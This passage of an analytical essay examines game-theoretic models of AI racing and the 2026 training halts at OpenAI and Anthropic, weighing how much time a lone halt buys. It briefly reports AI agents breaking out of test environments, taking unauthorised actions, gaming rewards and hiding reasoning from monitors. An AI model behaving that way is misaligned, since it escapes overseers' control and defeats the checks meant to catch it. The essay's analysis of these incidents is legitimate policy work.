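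She gives more support to a lone halt in a second model, where players divide their effort between safety and capabilities. In one example with fairly low danger, unaligned AI has a 7 per cent chance of causing doom and a further 7 per cent chance of locking in a mediocre future. The rival puts everything into capabilities. A player who puts everything into safety cannot finish first, but its work makes the rival half as safe as full safety effort would. Giving up the race is still the player's best choice, because it values a safer rival's victory more than an even chance of winning unsafely. The benefit here comes from the safety work, so a lab that halted and sent its staff home would not produce it.

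Grace reports that her friends object to this reasoning because the other side might ignore the safety research. It might also have worse values, or act more foolishly after winning, so trying to get there first would be worthwhile even for a small chance of a good future. She doubts that foreign values would turn out much worse than local ones if people had such intelligence to help them, but she accepts that the answer depends on many quantities. She claims only that the case for racing is far from obvious, and her models support that claim.

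The 2023 Time essay "AI Is Not an Arms Race" compares the situation to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could get across by stepping carefully, but one person sprints because he thinks he can do it more carefully than Bob, who might also sprint. The essay also points out that the players' payoffs can differ from everyone else's. Most people would hardly care whether Meta beat Microsoft, but the companies' investors and researchers might care a great deal.

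In the worked example, someone who values any safe outcome at 75, whichever lab wins, gets 52.5 − 0.30D if both labs race and 60 − 0.20D if one halts. That person would want one lab to halt alone at any positive D, even in the range where the labs are in a prisoner's dilemma. When D is 20, the halting lab loses 10.5 points, while the risk of catastrophe falls from 30 to 20 per cent. A prisoner's dilemma therefore means that a lone halt is bad for the lab that makes it, but the claim that the halt does the world no good needs separate evidence.

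An obvious objection to Grace is that the labs plainly are racing. Grace answers in *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026) that people can race without having good reason to. Cities may hurry to drag wooden horses through their gates before their enemies do, but that doesn't show that the horses contain treasure. Better information could change the mind of a rival that has misjudged its own interests. This is less help to a lab deciding whether to halt tomorrow, because a mistaken rival races just as fast as a well-informed one. Grace accepted in 2022 that doing nothing makes little sense against an opponent known to be racing by mistake, unless the player also talks to it. Carlsmith raises a harder case, in which a rival doesn't believe in the danger at all. That rival would race whatever others did and wouldn't want a joint slowdown, so the situation would be worse than either a stag hunt or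 a prisoner's dilemma.

### Why extra racers add danger

The worked example assumes that two racers are more dangerous than one. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, derived such a difference from the temptation to skimp on safety. Their model has five quantities:

- n is the number of teams competing to build the first powerful AI.
- c is a team's capability, drawn at random from between 0 and μ.
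- μ measures how much capability matters compared with taking risks.
- s is the level of safety a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- e is enmity, from 0 (a team doesn't care who succeeds) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

The team with the highest c − s builds the first AI, which succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds, and 0 after a disaster.

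Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, and that all choose the same s. Each then wins with probability 1/n. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning is worth se more to it than watching a rival win, so it gains εse/μ. But it also raises the risk of disaster by ε in the cases where it would have won anyway, which reduces its expected payoff by ε/n. In equilibrium the gain equals the loss, so s = μ/(en), capped at 1. The probability of disaster is therefore 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en.

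If each team knows only its own capability, the weaker teams take the greater risks. If every team knows every team's capability, the strongest team always wins and takes as much care as its lead allows. Its safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by e, again with a maximum of 1. The table applies the three formulas with μ set to 2.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
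|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Greater enmity between teams raises the risk of disaster, and having more teams also raises it in most conditions. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal, because a larger field then makes it more likely that the winner is a strong team with little need to take risks. Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that ignorance is always safest, because a team that doesn't know it is behind, or that a rival is close, has less reason to cut corners.

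The paper does not address whether a team should drop out, but its formulas can be used to work it out. Take three teams that know nobody's capability, with μ at 1 and enmity (e) at 0.5. Each chooses a safety level of two-thirds, so the risk of disaster is one in three and each team's expected payoff is 0.44. If one leaves, the other two have no reason to skimp on safety, and the risk falls to zero. The team that left then gets 0.5 because a rival is certain to succeed, so it gains by leaving even if nobody follows. At an enmity of 1, it would get nothing from a rival's success, so it would stay. Whether halting looks worthwhile to a lab can therefore depend on its opinion of its rivals. But the model leaves out rivals that are careless by temperament, which are the kind the careful labs say they fear.

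### Leads and responses in newer models

The teams in *Racing to the Precipice* choose only once, but real labs can watch one another and change speed. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can do both. Each firm chooses its development speed at every moment, from a pause to full speed, while safety knowledge advances at a steady but slower rate. Whenever the more advanced firm's capability is ahead of safety knowledge, a disaster could permanently end both firms' profits.

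Their main result divides risk into three ranges, much like the worked example. When the risk is low, racing is an equilibrium and lasting restraint is not. In a middle range, both racing and pacing are equilibria. When the risk is high, pacing remains an equilibrium but permanent racing does not, because the leader gains by slowing briefly even if its rival never slows. The boundaries between the ranges are (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, where g is the speed of safety progress as a fraction of full development speed, α is the rate at which a firm's profit grows with its own capability, and β is the rate at which that profit shrinks as its rival's capability grows. Faster safety progress lowers both boundaries, which makes restraint easier to sustain.

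One of their middle-range examples has a small leader exactly level with safety. If the leader slows down and its rival joins it after catching up, both stay safe from then on. If the rival races throughout, slowing and then resuming the race is worth 0.3396 to the leader, compared with 0.3448 for racing from the start. Slowing then loses the leader only about 1.5 per cent, so a modest chance that the rival would join it could justify the attempt.

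The effect of a pause also depends on who pauses, because the risk in this model comes from the most advanced system. A pause by the leader limits the risk until a rival catches up, but a pause by a follower leaves it unchanged. How long a real leader has depends on the gap between developers. A leader whose capabilities are already far ahead of safety may prefer to keep racing, because waiting for safety to catch up would mean giving up too much growth while the risk continued.

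Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, also found that unequal players can reach different decisions. In their model of two states, each state has one threshold for pausing when its rival pauses and another when its rival races. The pull towards racing is greatest between states of equal strength. When one state has a clear lead, a fourth outcome becomes possible, which they call "subversion". The leader pauses because it fears catastrophe and is likely to win anyway, while the weaker state races because it sees a small chance of overtaking. The leader's lone halt is rational even though its rival exploits it. The smaller the winner's advantage, the less severe the catastrophe has to be for a mutual pause to become stable.

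Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide their internal models until release, since a firm that secretly speeds up can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Armstrong and colleagues reach a different conclusion about information, but the results are compatible. Their model describes a race in which nobody can respond, so knowing that a rival is close only encourages risk-taking. When firms can respond to one another, each needs to see whether the other has really slowed. Frontier labs release models every few months and react to one another's releases, so Fudenberg and Koh's newer result probably applies better to them.

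These models each have two players, either firms or states. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) considers three labs, each choosing how much of its computing power to spend on capability research. A lab that speeds up improves its chance of winning a commercial prize but counts only a third of the danger it adds, because it ignores the other labs' losses. When all three race, each spends 50 per cent on such research and the probability of catastrophe is 75 per cent. Under a common rule that served their joint interests, each would spend 0.06 per cent and the probability would be 6 per cent. Each lab would then gain by speeding up again, so the labs would not keep a voluntary promise to stay at that level. In this respect the race resembles a prisoner's dilemma, even when the risk of catastrophe is very high.

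Gan nevertheless finds that one lab's restraint does some good. If one lab cuts its research to 0.06 per cent, its two rivals reduce theirs from 50 to 35 per cent, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 per cent. That is 27 per cent of the reduction a common rule would bring. If a lab slows down only slightly, its rivals also slow down when the prize is large compared with what each lab has at stake anyway, but speed up when it is small. Gan took the 75 per cent as an assumption from an AI Futures Project scenario, and fitted the strength of the competition so that the labs would race at the chosen speed. The figures therefore can't predict what a halt by Anthropic or OpenAI would achieve, but they show that a lone halt can lower the danger even when every lab has a selfish reason to race.

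## What labs halted alone in 2026, and how much time it bought

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each halted part of their work without any promise that a rival would do the same. None of these halts covered all of a company's capabilities work. The table lists the four main halts.

| Halt | What stopped | What went on | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, from late July | Reinforcement learning on its newest models intended for release; its largest planned run | Smaller training runs, other research, customer products | Two weeks, but longer for the largest run |
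| Anthropic, in August | Riskier reinforcement learning tasks for unreleased models | Less risky training tasks | Several weeks, and longer for some tasks |
| OpenAI, from 20 September | Training and internal use of its most capable models | Work that did not need those models | 11 days |
| Anthropic, from November | The start of pretraining for its next model | Smaller-scale research and development; sales of existing models | At least six weeks |

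### OpenAI's two halts

Both of OpenAI's halts came after its models took unauthorised actions outside their test environments. The company announced the first on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), four weeks after some of the restrictions began. On 20 July, it had temporarily shut down a service that it used for training, according to its later account, *Research acceleration* (2026). The two-week pause in reinforcement learning began in late July, according to Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (2026).

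Other parts of this halt lasted longer than two weeks. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 18 August, while staff used smaller runs to test the new safeguards. On 7 August the company had also restricted work on Astra, an upcoming model, after early evidence that it might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's safety framework. Many Astra jobs had to wait until staff could move them to more secure systems, with priority for safety and alignment jobs. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that other research and work on customer products continued, and that OpenAI had never before paused any part of AI development over safety.

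OpenAI wrote that the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays" to frontier research, but it gave no total. It did estimate that continuing monitoring takes roughly a fifth as much computing power as running the monitored models. Experts told Fortune, Forlini's magazine, that the computing power for investigating the July incident probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (刘, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that OpenAI earned $6.7 billion in revenue from April to June. Even $15 million is only about 0.2 per cent of that. The lost research time may well have cost more than the computing power.

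The first halt covered training but not releases. According to 刘, Altman commented on the August announcement that OpenAI still expected to release a new model soon and that the pause would affect later releases. A lab that stops training can still launch finished models. It is unclear whether OpenAI launched one while its training was halted, but it held DevDay, its developer conference, on 29 September despite the second halt.

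The second halt was shorter, but it stopped the use of models as well as their training. After an incident on 20 September, OpenAI stopped training its most advanced models. Kahn quoted Micah Carroll, who leads the company's preparations for recursive self-improvement, as writing that "all inference for our most capable models remains stopped". OpenAI's own researchers therefore could not use those models, including for work on their successors. The company said it would resume only after confirming that its fix worked and attacking its own system to find other weaknesses.

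OpenAI resumed training on 1 October after an 11-day halt, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company announced the restart on 23 October and said it had barred internet access for frontier training.

The public therefore learned of the first pause after it had ended, and of the second restart about three weeks after it happened. In August, 刘 reported that internet users were asking what evidence they would ever see that the new safeguards worked. Some suspected that labs would start using safety pauses as an excuse for training runs that had gone badly. A company can't easily answer that suspicion if outsiders couldn't check the pause while it lasted.

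### Anthropic's halts

Anthropic first responded to OpenAI's announcement by saying that its own guardrails prevented the behaviour that might require such a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Thirteen days after the announcement, Anthropic disclosed its own partial pause in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). For several weeks it had stopped using its riskier reinforcement learning environments with unreleased models. An environment is the setting in which a model attempts a task and receives a score. By 31 August most reinforcement learning had resumed, though some environments still needed a manual review or a newer monitoring tool.

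Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, wrote that Anthropic had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks, but Anthropic itself described pausing only some of the environments.

The delay that Amodei announced on 30 November was instead meant to give Anthropic time to protect its model weights better and improve the next model's alignment. According to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), he said that neither a security incident nor a credible concern about one had prompted it. The company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

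Anthropic also took measures that received less attention. Rojas reported that it paused the general release of new frontier models until it had improved its tools for detecting misuse, and limited internal use of one frontier model until it had done more testing. Before moving the latest group of more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work, it had indefinitely reassigned dozens of others. During the experimental 14-day waiting period for each new model that "advances the frontier", Anthropic may not use the model for research on making future models more capable.

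Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because American labs have such short leads over one another. But Anthropic continued its smaller-scale research and development, which he expects to make up for "some (but far from all)" of the delay. So the next model should arrive less than six weeks late if the company restarts on schedule.

### The most that a lone halt can delay the frontier

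When one lab halts, the frontier, which is the highest level of ability that any lab has reached, may be delayed by less than that lab's own model. Suppose several labs are working towards a model that can do a researcher's whole job, and the leader is L months ahead of the runner-up. If the leader halts for H months and the runner-up keeps its speed, the leader gets there H months late and the runner-up gets there L months after the leader would have. The world has such a model as soon as either lab does, so the frontier is delayed by H or L months, whichever is smaller.

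If the leading lab is two months ahead and halts for six months, it delays the frontier by two months. The runner-up catches up after two months and leads for the remaining four, so the lab that halted is four months behind when it restarts.

Research that continues during the halt shortens the delay. If the lab still progresses at a fraction r of its normal speed, it loses only (1 − r)H months. It can therefore delay the frontier by at most the smaller of (1 − r)H and L. The table shows this limit for hypothetical cases.

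| Lab's position | Halt | Progress that continues | Delay to the frontier | Position afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months ahead | 1 month | None | 1 month | 1 month ahead |
| 2 months ahead | 6 months | None | 2 months | 4 months behind |
| 2 months ahead | 6 months | Half | 2 months | 1 month behind |
| 2 months ahead | 6 months | Three-quarters | 1.5 months | 2 weeks ahead |
| 1 month behind | 6 months | None | None | 7 months behind |

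In the last row, the follower's halt doesn't delay the frontier, because the leader reaches each new level on the same day it would have anyway. But if the follower was about to overtake the leader and would have reached a level three weeks before anyone else, its halt can delay the frontier by up to three weeks.

Labs often don't know which of them is ahead, because they can't see one another's unreleased models. Suppose a lab thinks it has a 50% chance of being two months ahead and a 50% chance of being behind. A complete six-week halt would set the lab back six weeks either way, but would delay the frontier by three weeks on average.

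If a leading lab is two months ahead and halts completely for two months, it uses up its lead, and halting again the next year will achieve nothing unless it has pulled ahead again. This is a reason to save the halt for when a delay would be most useful, if the lab can recognise that time.

The bound depends on rivals keeping the same speed. Followers may learn from the leader's products and published results, so its halt could slow them too and delay the frontier by more than L. Rivals could also speed up by hiring the leader's staff and winning its customers. If they slow down out of caution, the bound does not apply, because it describes a halt that nobody else joins.

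OpenAI and Anthropic may have come close to a joint halt in August 2026 without agreeing to one. OpenAI's largest run was on hold that month, and Anthropic had stopped using its riskier training environments for several weeks. When the two leading labs halt at the same time, the resulting delay can be at most as long as their lead over the third lab, which may be longer than the gap between the two. But both companies continued many other projects, so the actual delay was probably much shorter than that.

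If OpenAI was in the lead, its two-week pause delayed the frontier by at most two weeks and its September halt by at most 11 days. Suspending its largest run may have added to the two weeks. If OpenAI was behind, neither halt delayed the frontier.

Besides delaying the frontier, a halt can make a lab's own work safer, and the bound on how much time the world gains doesn't limit that benefit. OpenAI stopped mainly to repair its test systems. Those repairs reduce the danger from its models whether or not it is in the lead, because a lab in third place can also cause an accident.

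### How long the leads are

How much a lab can achieve by halting alone depends on how far it is ahead of its rivals. Amodei estimates that American labs are at most a few months apart, and that they lead Chinese models by no more than six to twelve months in most cases. He has an interest in how people see the race, which is a reason to treat both figures as rough.

The American lead over China limits how long a halt by all American labs could delay the frontier. Suppose every American lab stopped for six months and the best Chinese lab continued at the same pace. The halt would delay the frontier by three months if the American lead were three months, and by the full six if the lead were six months or more.

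A lab that halts alone can delay the frontier by no more than its lead over its nearest rival, which is probably American. Amodei's "few months" is an upper limit on that lead, which is often smaller. If Anthropic is one month ahead, a six-week delay can hold back the frontier by a month at most, even if all its other research stops. If it is three months ahead, the delay could hold back the frontier by the full six weeks.

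### The AI Futures Project's estimates

The day after Amodei announced Anthropic's measures, the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, published estimates of what the measures would achieve. Lifland gives results for two milestones. The first is AI that matches the best human researchers and fully automates AI research, and the second is AI that can do nearly all white-collar work.

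| Measure | What it delays | Median delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |
| 14-day waiting period, kept up throughout | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day waiting period, kept up throughout | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
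| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months |

The first result, a gain of two to three days from a six-week delay, is surprisingly small. The formula above gives this figure if 93 to 95 per cent of normal progress continues. The gain is probably so small because pretraining is only one source of progress. While the run is delayed, Anthropic can keep improving its training methods and existing models, then apply what it has learned to the new run in January. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the gain.

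If the length of the tasks that AI can complete doubles every four months, as Anthropic reported in June, it grows by about 27 per cent in six weeks but by less than 2 per cent in three days.

Amodei expects research to make up far less of the delay than this, but he and Lifland are measuring different things. Amodei is talking about the schedule of one model, which could arrive several weeks late and hardly affect the date when AI automates research, if the work leading to that milestone continued in the meantime. His estimate is more relevant to a customer waiting for the next Claude than to someone worried about loss of control, for whom Lifland's is more useful, although it comes from modeling events that haven't happened yet.

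A waiting period has more effect because it recurs. Each new model goes unused for a fortnight before it can speed up work on the next, and the lost days add up. This may be why the later milestone is delayed more than the earlier one. The delay also grows roughly in proportion to the wait. The waiting period Amodei wants the law to require is four to six times as long as Anthropic's own, and the estimated delays are about four to five times as long.

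Lifland says the estimates are highly uncertain and each is the middle of a wide range. He also assumes, generously, that the longer waiting period begins in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement to a model. Anthropic's promise covers only models that advance the frontier. If a lab could improve a model in small steps and use each version immediately, the waiting period would have much less effect.

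The number of labs that follow the rule matters even more. A legal waiting period would bind every American frontier lab, so its effect would be limited mainly by their lead over China. Only Anthropic has promised the 14-day wait. That wait would delay the frontier by two and then four weeks only if Anthropic's rivals adopted it too or Anthropic were far enough ahead. If Anthropic led by ten days, it could delay the frontier by ten days at most, however long it kept waiting. The estimates are therefore best read as the delay the rule could cause if all the leading labs followed it.

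Even so, Lifland calls the 14-day commitment "non-negligible" and sees value in practising the technique. A lab that has worked under a short wait will know which exceptions its engineers ask for and how to check that they comply. That knowledge would help if a longer wait became law.

### Whether a lab catches up after a halt

Some of the delay may disappear when work resumes, because new chips keep arriving during a halt and researchers elsewhere keep finding better methods. The lab can't recover the unused chip time, but it may be able to train a larger model than the one it postponed.

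Suppose a lab's computing power doubles every six months and each doubling is enough for a new generation of models. If the lab cancels one run and waits six months, it can still train the following generation on the original schedule. The halt only removes the model in between, so the next jump in ability is twice as large and researchers lose a model they could have studied for early signs of trouble. At the same rate of growth, a six-week delay would give the lab about 17 per cent more computing power for its run.

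This is a good objection to long halts followed by a rush, but it is weaker against short halts. A lab can also partly avoid the problem by keeping the postponed run to its original size, though it would then have to leave its extra chips idle or use them for something else, such as safety research.

OpenAI's data show that a lab can also make up for a halt while it lasts by using the chips for other work. In the reinforcement learning work OpenAI analysed, computing power for Astra-class models fell by 59.2 per cent in the week after the company restricted Astra on 7 August. Computing power for other models rose by 17.2 per cent, which offset about 85 per cent of the drop. These figures imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the total, which fell by only about 2 per cent. OpenAI concluded that "compute remains valuable and flexible" when new controls come in.

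The restrictions of 20 July, by contrast, applied to a service that the company used for training in general, and computing power for reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams adapted. Researchers can move to another model when work on one is halted, but a halt on something every project needs is harder to work around.

Still, the August data cover one week at one company, and they measure chip use rather than progress. Experiments on a weaker model may teach researchers less about the frontier, so the restriction could have slowed OpenAI even though its chips were busy. OpenAI suggests that discussions of pacing should include what labs do with the chips that a restriction frees. Lifland favours a cap on labs' computing power for AI research, which would prevent this kind of switch if it covered every model.

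### What the time is for

A delay helps only if people use it to do work that will reduce the danger and that they can finish in time.

Security engineering can produce results in weeks. During its first halt, OpenAI isolated risky jobs more strictly and extended its monitoring. It now aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and expects them to pause the job if they can't rule out a real problem within another 30. These measures remain useful after training resumes, but they were not sufficient. A month after OpenAI announced them, the incident of 20 September exposed a gap in its network controls.

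Alignment research has no such timetable. More than 100 people working for six weeks do about eleven and a half person-years of work. That is considerable for a defined engineering problem, but a very small part of what the world needs if Lifland is right that alignment will take many years. Anthropic could also have moved these people without delaying the run, and they may stay in their new jobs long after it begins, so some of the benefit that people credit to the delay may come from moving them.

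Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, called the summer halts "a good first step" in an early September interview with Nolan. He wanted companies to use the extra time for serious preventative controls, which he thought were still missing. He spoke after OpenAI announced its new safeguards and before the incident that led to its second halt.

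Amodei argues that a pause in 2023 would have come too early. One reason to agree is that researchers might have learned little about deception or loss of control from six months of studying that year's models. A leading lab that halted alone and used up its lead in 2023 might also not have had one in 2026, and three years of new chips and methods could have eroded the delay.

But some useful work doesn't require a dangerous model. The 2023 open letter called for shared safety rules and outside audits, and labs could have started on both with the models they had. They could also have built better monitoring. Before the summer of 2026, OpenAI did not monitor every training run in which a model used tools, because it concentrated on those it considered riskiest. So labs could have started preparing in 2023 for models that might deceive people, even if it may have been too early to learn much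 about how models do this.

Labs could have done that preparation without halting, but Anthropic's experience in the spring of 2026 suggests that a halt can help reviewers clear a backlog when extra staff alone might not. The company was producing new training environments faster than its staff and tools could check them. In April it froze all changes to the environments for about a month, although it did not stop training altogether. Reviewers could catch up because their colleagues had stopped adding to the backlog. They found problems in more than 10 per cent of the environments in use, including broken tasks and ways for a model to earn rewards by cheating, and reinstated those environments only after fixing them. Anthropic admits that some flawed environments still get through.

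## What a lab gives up when it steps back

A lab that halts to buy time also gives up some of the good it was doing as one of the leaders. Anthropic's founders started the company in the belief that this good is large, and people who share that belief give five reasons for it:

- Safety researchers need the strongest models to study.
- Rivals copy what a successful company does.
- Governments listen to industry leaders.
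- Revenue pays for safety work.
- Talented people who couldn't do frontier research at a careful lab would do it at a careless one.

Someone can accept any one of these reasons without accepting the others, and most of them are far weaker objections to a six-week halt than to a permanent one.

### The race to the top

In his essay of 30 November, Amodei restated Anthropic's strategy, which he calls the race to the top. He believes that a company that builds AI carefully can lower the risk from other developers' models as well as its own. Other companies can adopt the safety methods it publishes. Its responsible practices attract the best staff, which pushes rivals to adopt similar practices, and its detailed accounts of risk help the public oversee the industry. Amodei insists that the strategy does not mean hurrying to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI.

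His main example is recruitment. He writes that many of the thousands of candidates Anthropic has recruited joined because of some responsible practice, which he calls X. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down that X was the reason. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies become much more interested in X "almost without fail". *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why* (Fore, 2026) reports that he told the same story at a conference in 2024. In that version, the rival "gets really sick of it" after five refusals and soon has a team doing the same thing.

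The story is plausible, because the labs compete hard for a small number of researchers, but it is weak evidence. Amodei names neither a practice nor a company, and he is describing the success of his own strategy. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, likes the idea but points out in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that people who want a job at Anthropic have to fit its culture, so they have a reason to say that one of its practices attracted them even if they would have come anyway. Rivals may then overestimate how much that practice matters to recruits.

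Amodei argues that the strategy works better for the leading company, which can pull others upward with more force, but he admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field". In a footnote he adds that it still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading, though not "quite as powerfully". He had made the advantage sound much larger in October, when he replied to Nathan Calvin, chief strategy officer of the advocacy group Encode AI, that the forces behind the race to the top are "hugely more effective" when the company is at the frontier. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the exchange.

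Both statements can be true, because a company can be at the frontier without being first. Leads are so short that a lab in second or third place after a brief halt is still close enough to hire well and set an example, but after a year-long halt it might not be. The footnote therefore weakens the case against short halts much more than the case against long ones. It also conflicts with Anthropic's comment, after the White House accord on AI safety in September, that "you can't do safety from second place". That comment was on Calvin's list of complaints, and Amodei conceded that the company could have handled this better.

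### What rivals have copied

Safety frameworks are the best-known practice that spread from Anthropic to its rivals, or at least appeared at Anthropic first. Anthropic published its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in September 2023. OpenAI published a framework that December and Google DeepMind did in May 2024. By 2025, a dozen companies had one.

The order in which the frameworks appeared is consistent with imitation, but the companies had other reasons to adopt them. The evaluation group METR had helped develop the idea and was promoting it in 2023. The British government held an international AI safety summit that November. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised governments that they would publish frameworks. California and New York have since passed laws requiring large developers to have them. *Two Anthropics*, an essay updated in August 2026, argues that similar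 frameworks at rival labs don't prove that Anthropic caused a race to the top, because shared regulatory pressure could also explain them.

If a company adopted a framework after promising a government it would, that is weak evidence that it copied Anthropic. The evidence is stronger for OpenAI, which adopted its framework within three months of Anthropic and before any law required it, though METR or the British summit could also have influenced it. Anthropic may also have influenced companies through governments, which find it easier to require what a company already does. If so, Anthropic deserves some credit for frameworks at companies that paid no attention to it. The pseudonymous CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, calls the strategy deeply flawed but thinks Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices.

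Rivals have not copied everything Anthropic does. Constantin (2026) reports in *I take responsibility* that Amodei told Calvin that Anthropic's safeguards against biological weapons are so strict that biologists joke about them, and that competitors sometimes use this as a selling point against it. Although a practice that wins recruits can spread through hiring, rivals have a reason to do the opposite when a practice annoys customers.

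A leading lab can also lower the standard. Calvin accuses Anthropic of being the first company to write, alongside its main policy, a weaker "frontier compliance framework" that has no binding provisions on internal deployment. Amodei defends it as necessary for flexibility. If rivals copy the leading lab's safeguards, they will probably copy its exemptions too.

### Safety research without new models

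Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) first set out the company's claim that safety research needs frontier models. Some dangers appear only in models capable of them. Researchers could hardly have studied how a model hides its reasoning from monitors before any model could do that. Some safety methods also depend on capable models. In Constitutional AI, for example, a model uses written principles to criticise and correct its own answers, which reduces the need for human feedback. A weak model would criticise its answers poorly. The incidents of 2026 support the claim. The OpenAI agents that broke out of their test environment ran on unreleased models, and weaker models might never have exposed the gap in the environment's defences.

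But a lab can study strong models without training stronger ones. Anthropic and OpenAI already have models that many of their own employees doubt they can control. A lab could stop capabilities work, keep selling the models it has, and use its researchers and chips to find out why those models game their rewards and how to detect when they disguise their reasoning. If Amodei is right about how much researchers can learn from today's models, this work would keep the lab busy for a long time.

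That work would become less valuable as rivals built newer models. A method that controlled the halted lab's models might fail on the newer ones, and the lab could not find out without access to them. Amodei's proposals might provide some of that access. He wants every frontier lab to accept embedded evaluators, outside experts who can see nearly everything an employee can, and Anthropic has begun working with some. If its rivals did the same, people who don't train frontier models could study the strongest ones, though a company might still refuse evaluators from a competitor.

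Grace models a similar choice, in which a player leaves the race to work on safety. The benefit of leaving depends on the winner using that player's safety work. A lab that had stopped competing would have little commercial reason to keep its safety methods secret, but it couldn't make a rival in a hurry adopt a method that slowed training.

CA23 argues that Anthropic's real strategy is to race to the most capable AI it thinks it can control, pause to use its lead for alignment research, and then resume. Pausing then rather than now would give researchers better models to study, and perhaps AI assistants good enough to speed up the work. But it would also leave less room for error if the company had misjudged what it could control. CA23 expects Anthropic's lead to be less than a month by then. If that is right, racing does little to secure a useful pause.

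### Governments, money and staff

A successful lab has several advantages with governments. Officials want to hear from the companies whose products they may regulate, and a leading company can ask for common limits without seeming to want them because it is behind. Amodei cites Anthropic's part in SB 53, California's AI safety law, which the company supported when regulation was unpopular. Another possible example is his September essay, which committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators. Seventeen days later, the White House published its accord, which he says advocated similar steps across the industry. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, 2026).

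But the accord did not ask anyone to slow down. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Two months later, Amodei asked Congress for binding rules, but his proposals were coolly received outside Anthropic, according to Terry (2026) in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*. Being a leader in AI evidently gets a company heard, but so far the federal government has mainly adopted the parts of its advice that don't slow development.

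A company with a business to protect may also ask for too little regulation. In October the press obtained a draft federal bill that Anthropic had shared with a few congressional offices. Calvin objected that it would override significant parts of state law and make it extremely hard for the federal government to block a dangerous system. Mowshowitz thought it was not clearly better than passing nothing. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that policymakers had wanted to see the company's published ideas as a bill, and that the draft left out some of what the company would like to become law (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). In November Amodei wrote that a federal bill should be mainly a floor, with states free to go further in most areas.

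The argument from revenue is weaker than it was a year ago. Anthropic's stock market listing in November raised $81 billion, according to Fore, or about $15 million for each of its 5,300 employees. That would pay for a great deal of safety research even if the company never sold a new model again. But Calvin's list includes deals for $500 billion of computing power, more than six times what the listing raised. If Anthropic must pay for that computing power even if it stops training new models, it needs a leading lab's revenue. Part of the need for revenue therefore comes from the decision to remain a leading lab, and a lab that planned to halt could reduce that need by signing smaller contracts.

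Anthropic has already accepted one large commercial loss without losing its position. It had its Mythos-class models in February 2026 but let only a small group of cyber-defence partners use them until June, when it had stronger safeguards against their use for hacking and made them generally available. Constantin reported that Amodei wrote that the company had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk" of a lead of several months. Yet by the end of November Anthropic was the world's most valuable AI company, worth $1.35 trillion. But delaying a release is an easier test than halting training.

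Staff might leave a halted lab to work on the newest models elsewhere, or because they expect its shares to fall. If they joined less careful companies, the halt would speed up the lab's rivals. But people who chose Anthropic for its responsible practices are among the least likely to do that. Some critics of the company say dozens of its capabilities researchers would refuse to do the same work at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. If so, many of them would stop doing capabilities work altogether. They would not have to return to it for the money, since the average employee's stake was worth more than $40 million at the listing price.

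Amodei's account of recruiting is hard to reconcile with the fear of losing staff. The more a lab's employees care about safety, the less likely they are to leave because it halts for safety reasons. A lab that hired mainly through pay and prestige would run a greater risk of losing people.

### Whether Anthropic sped up the race

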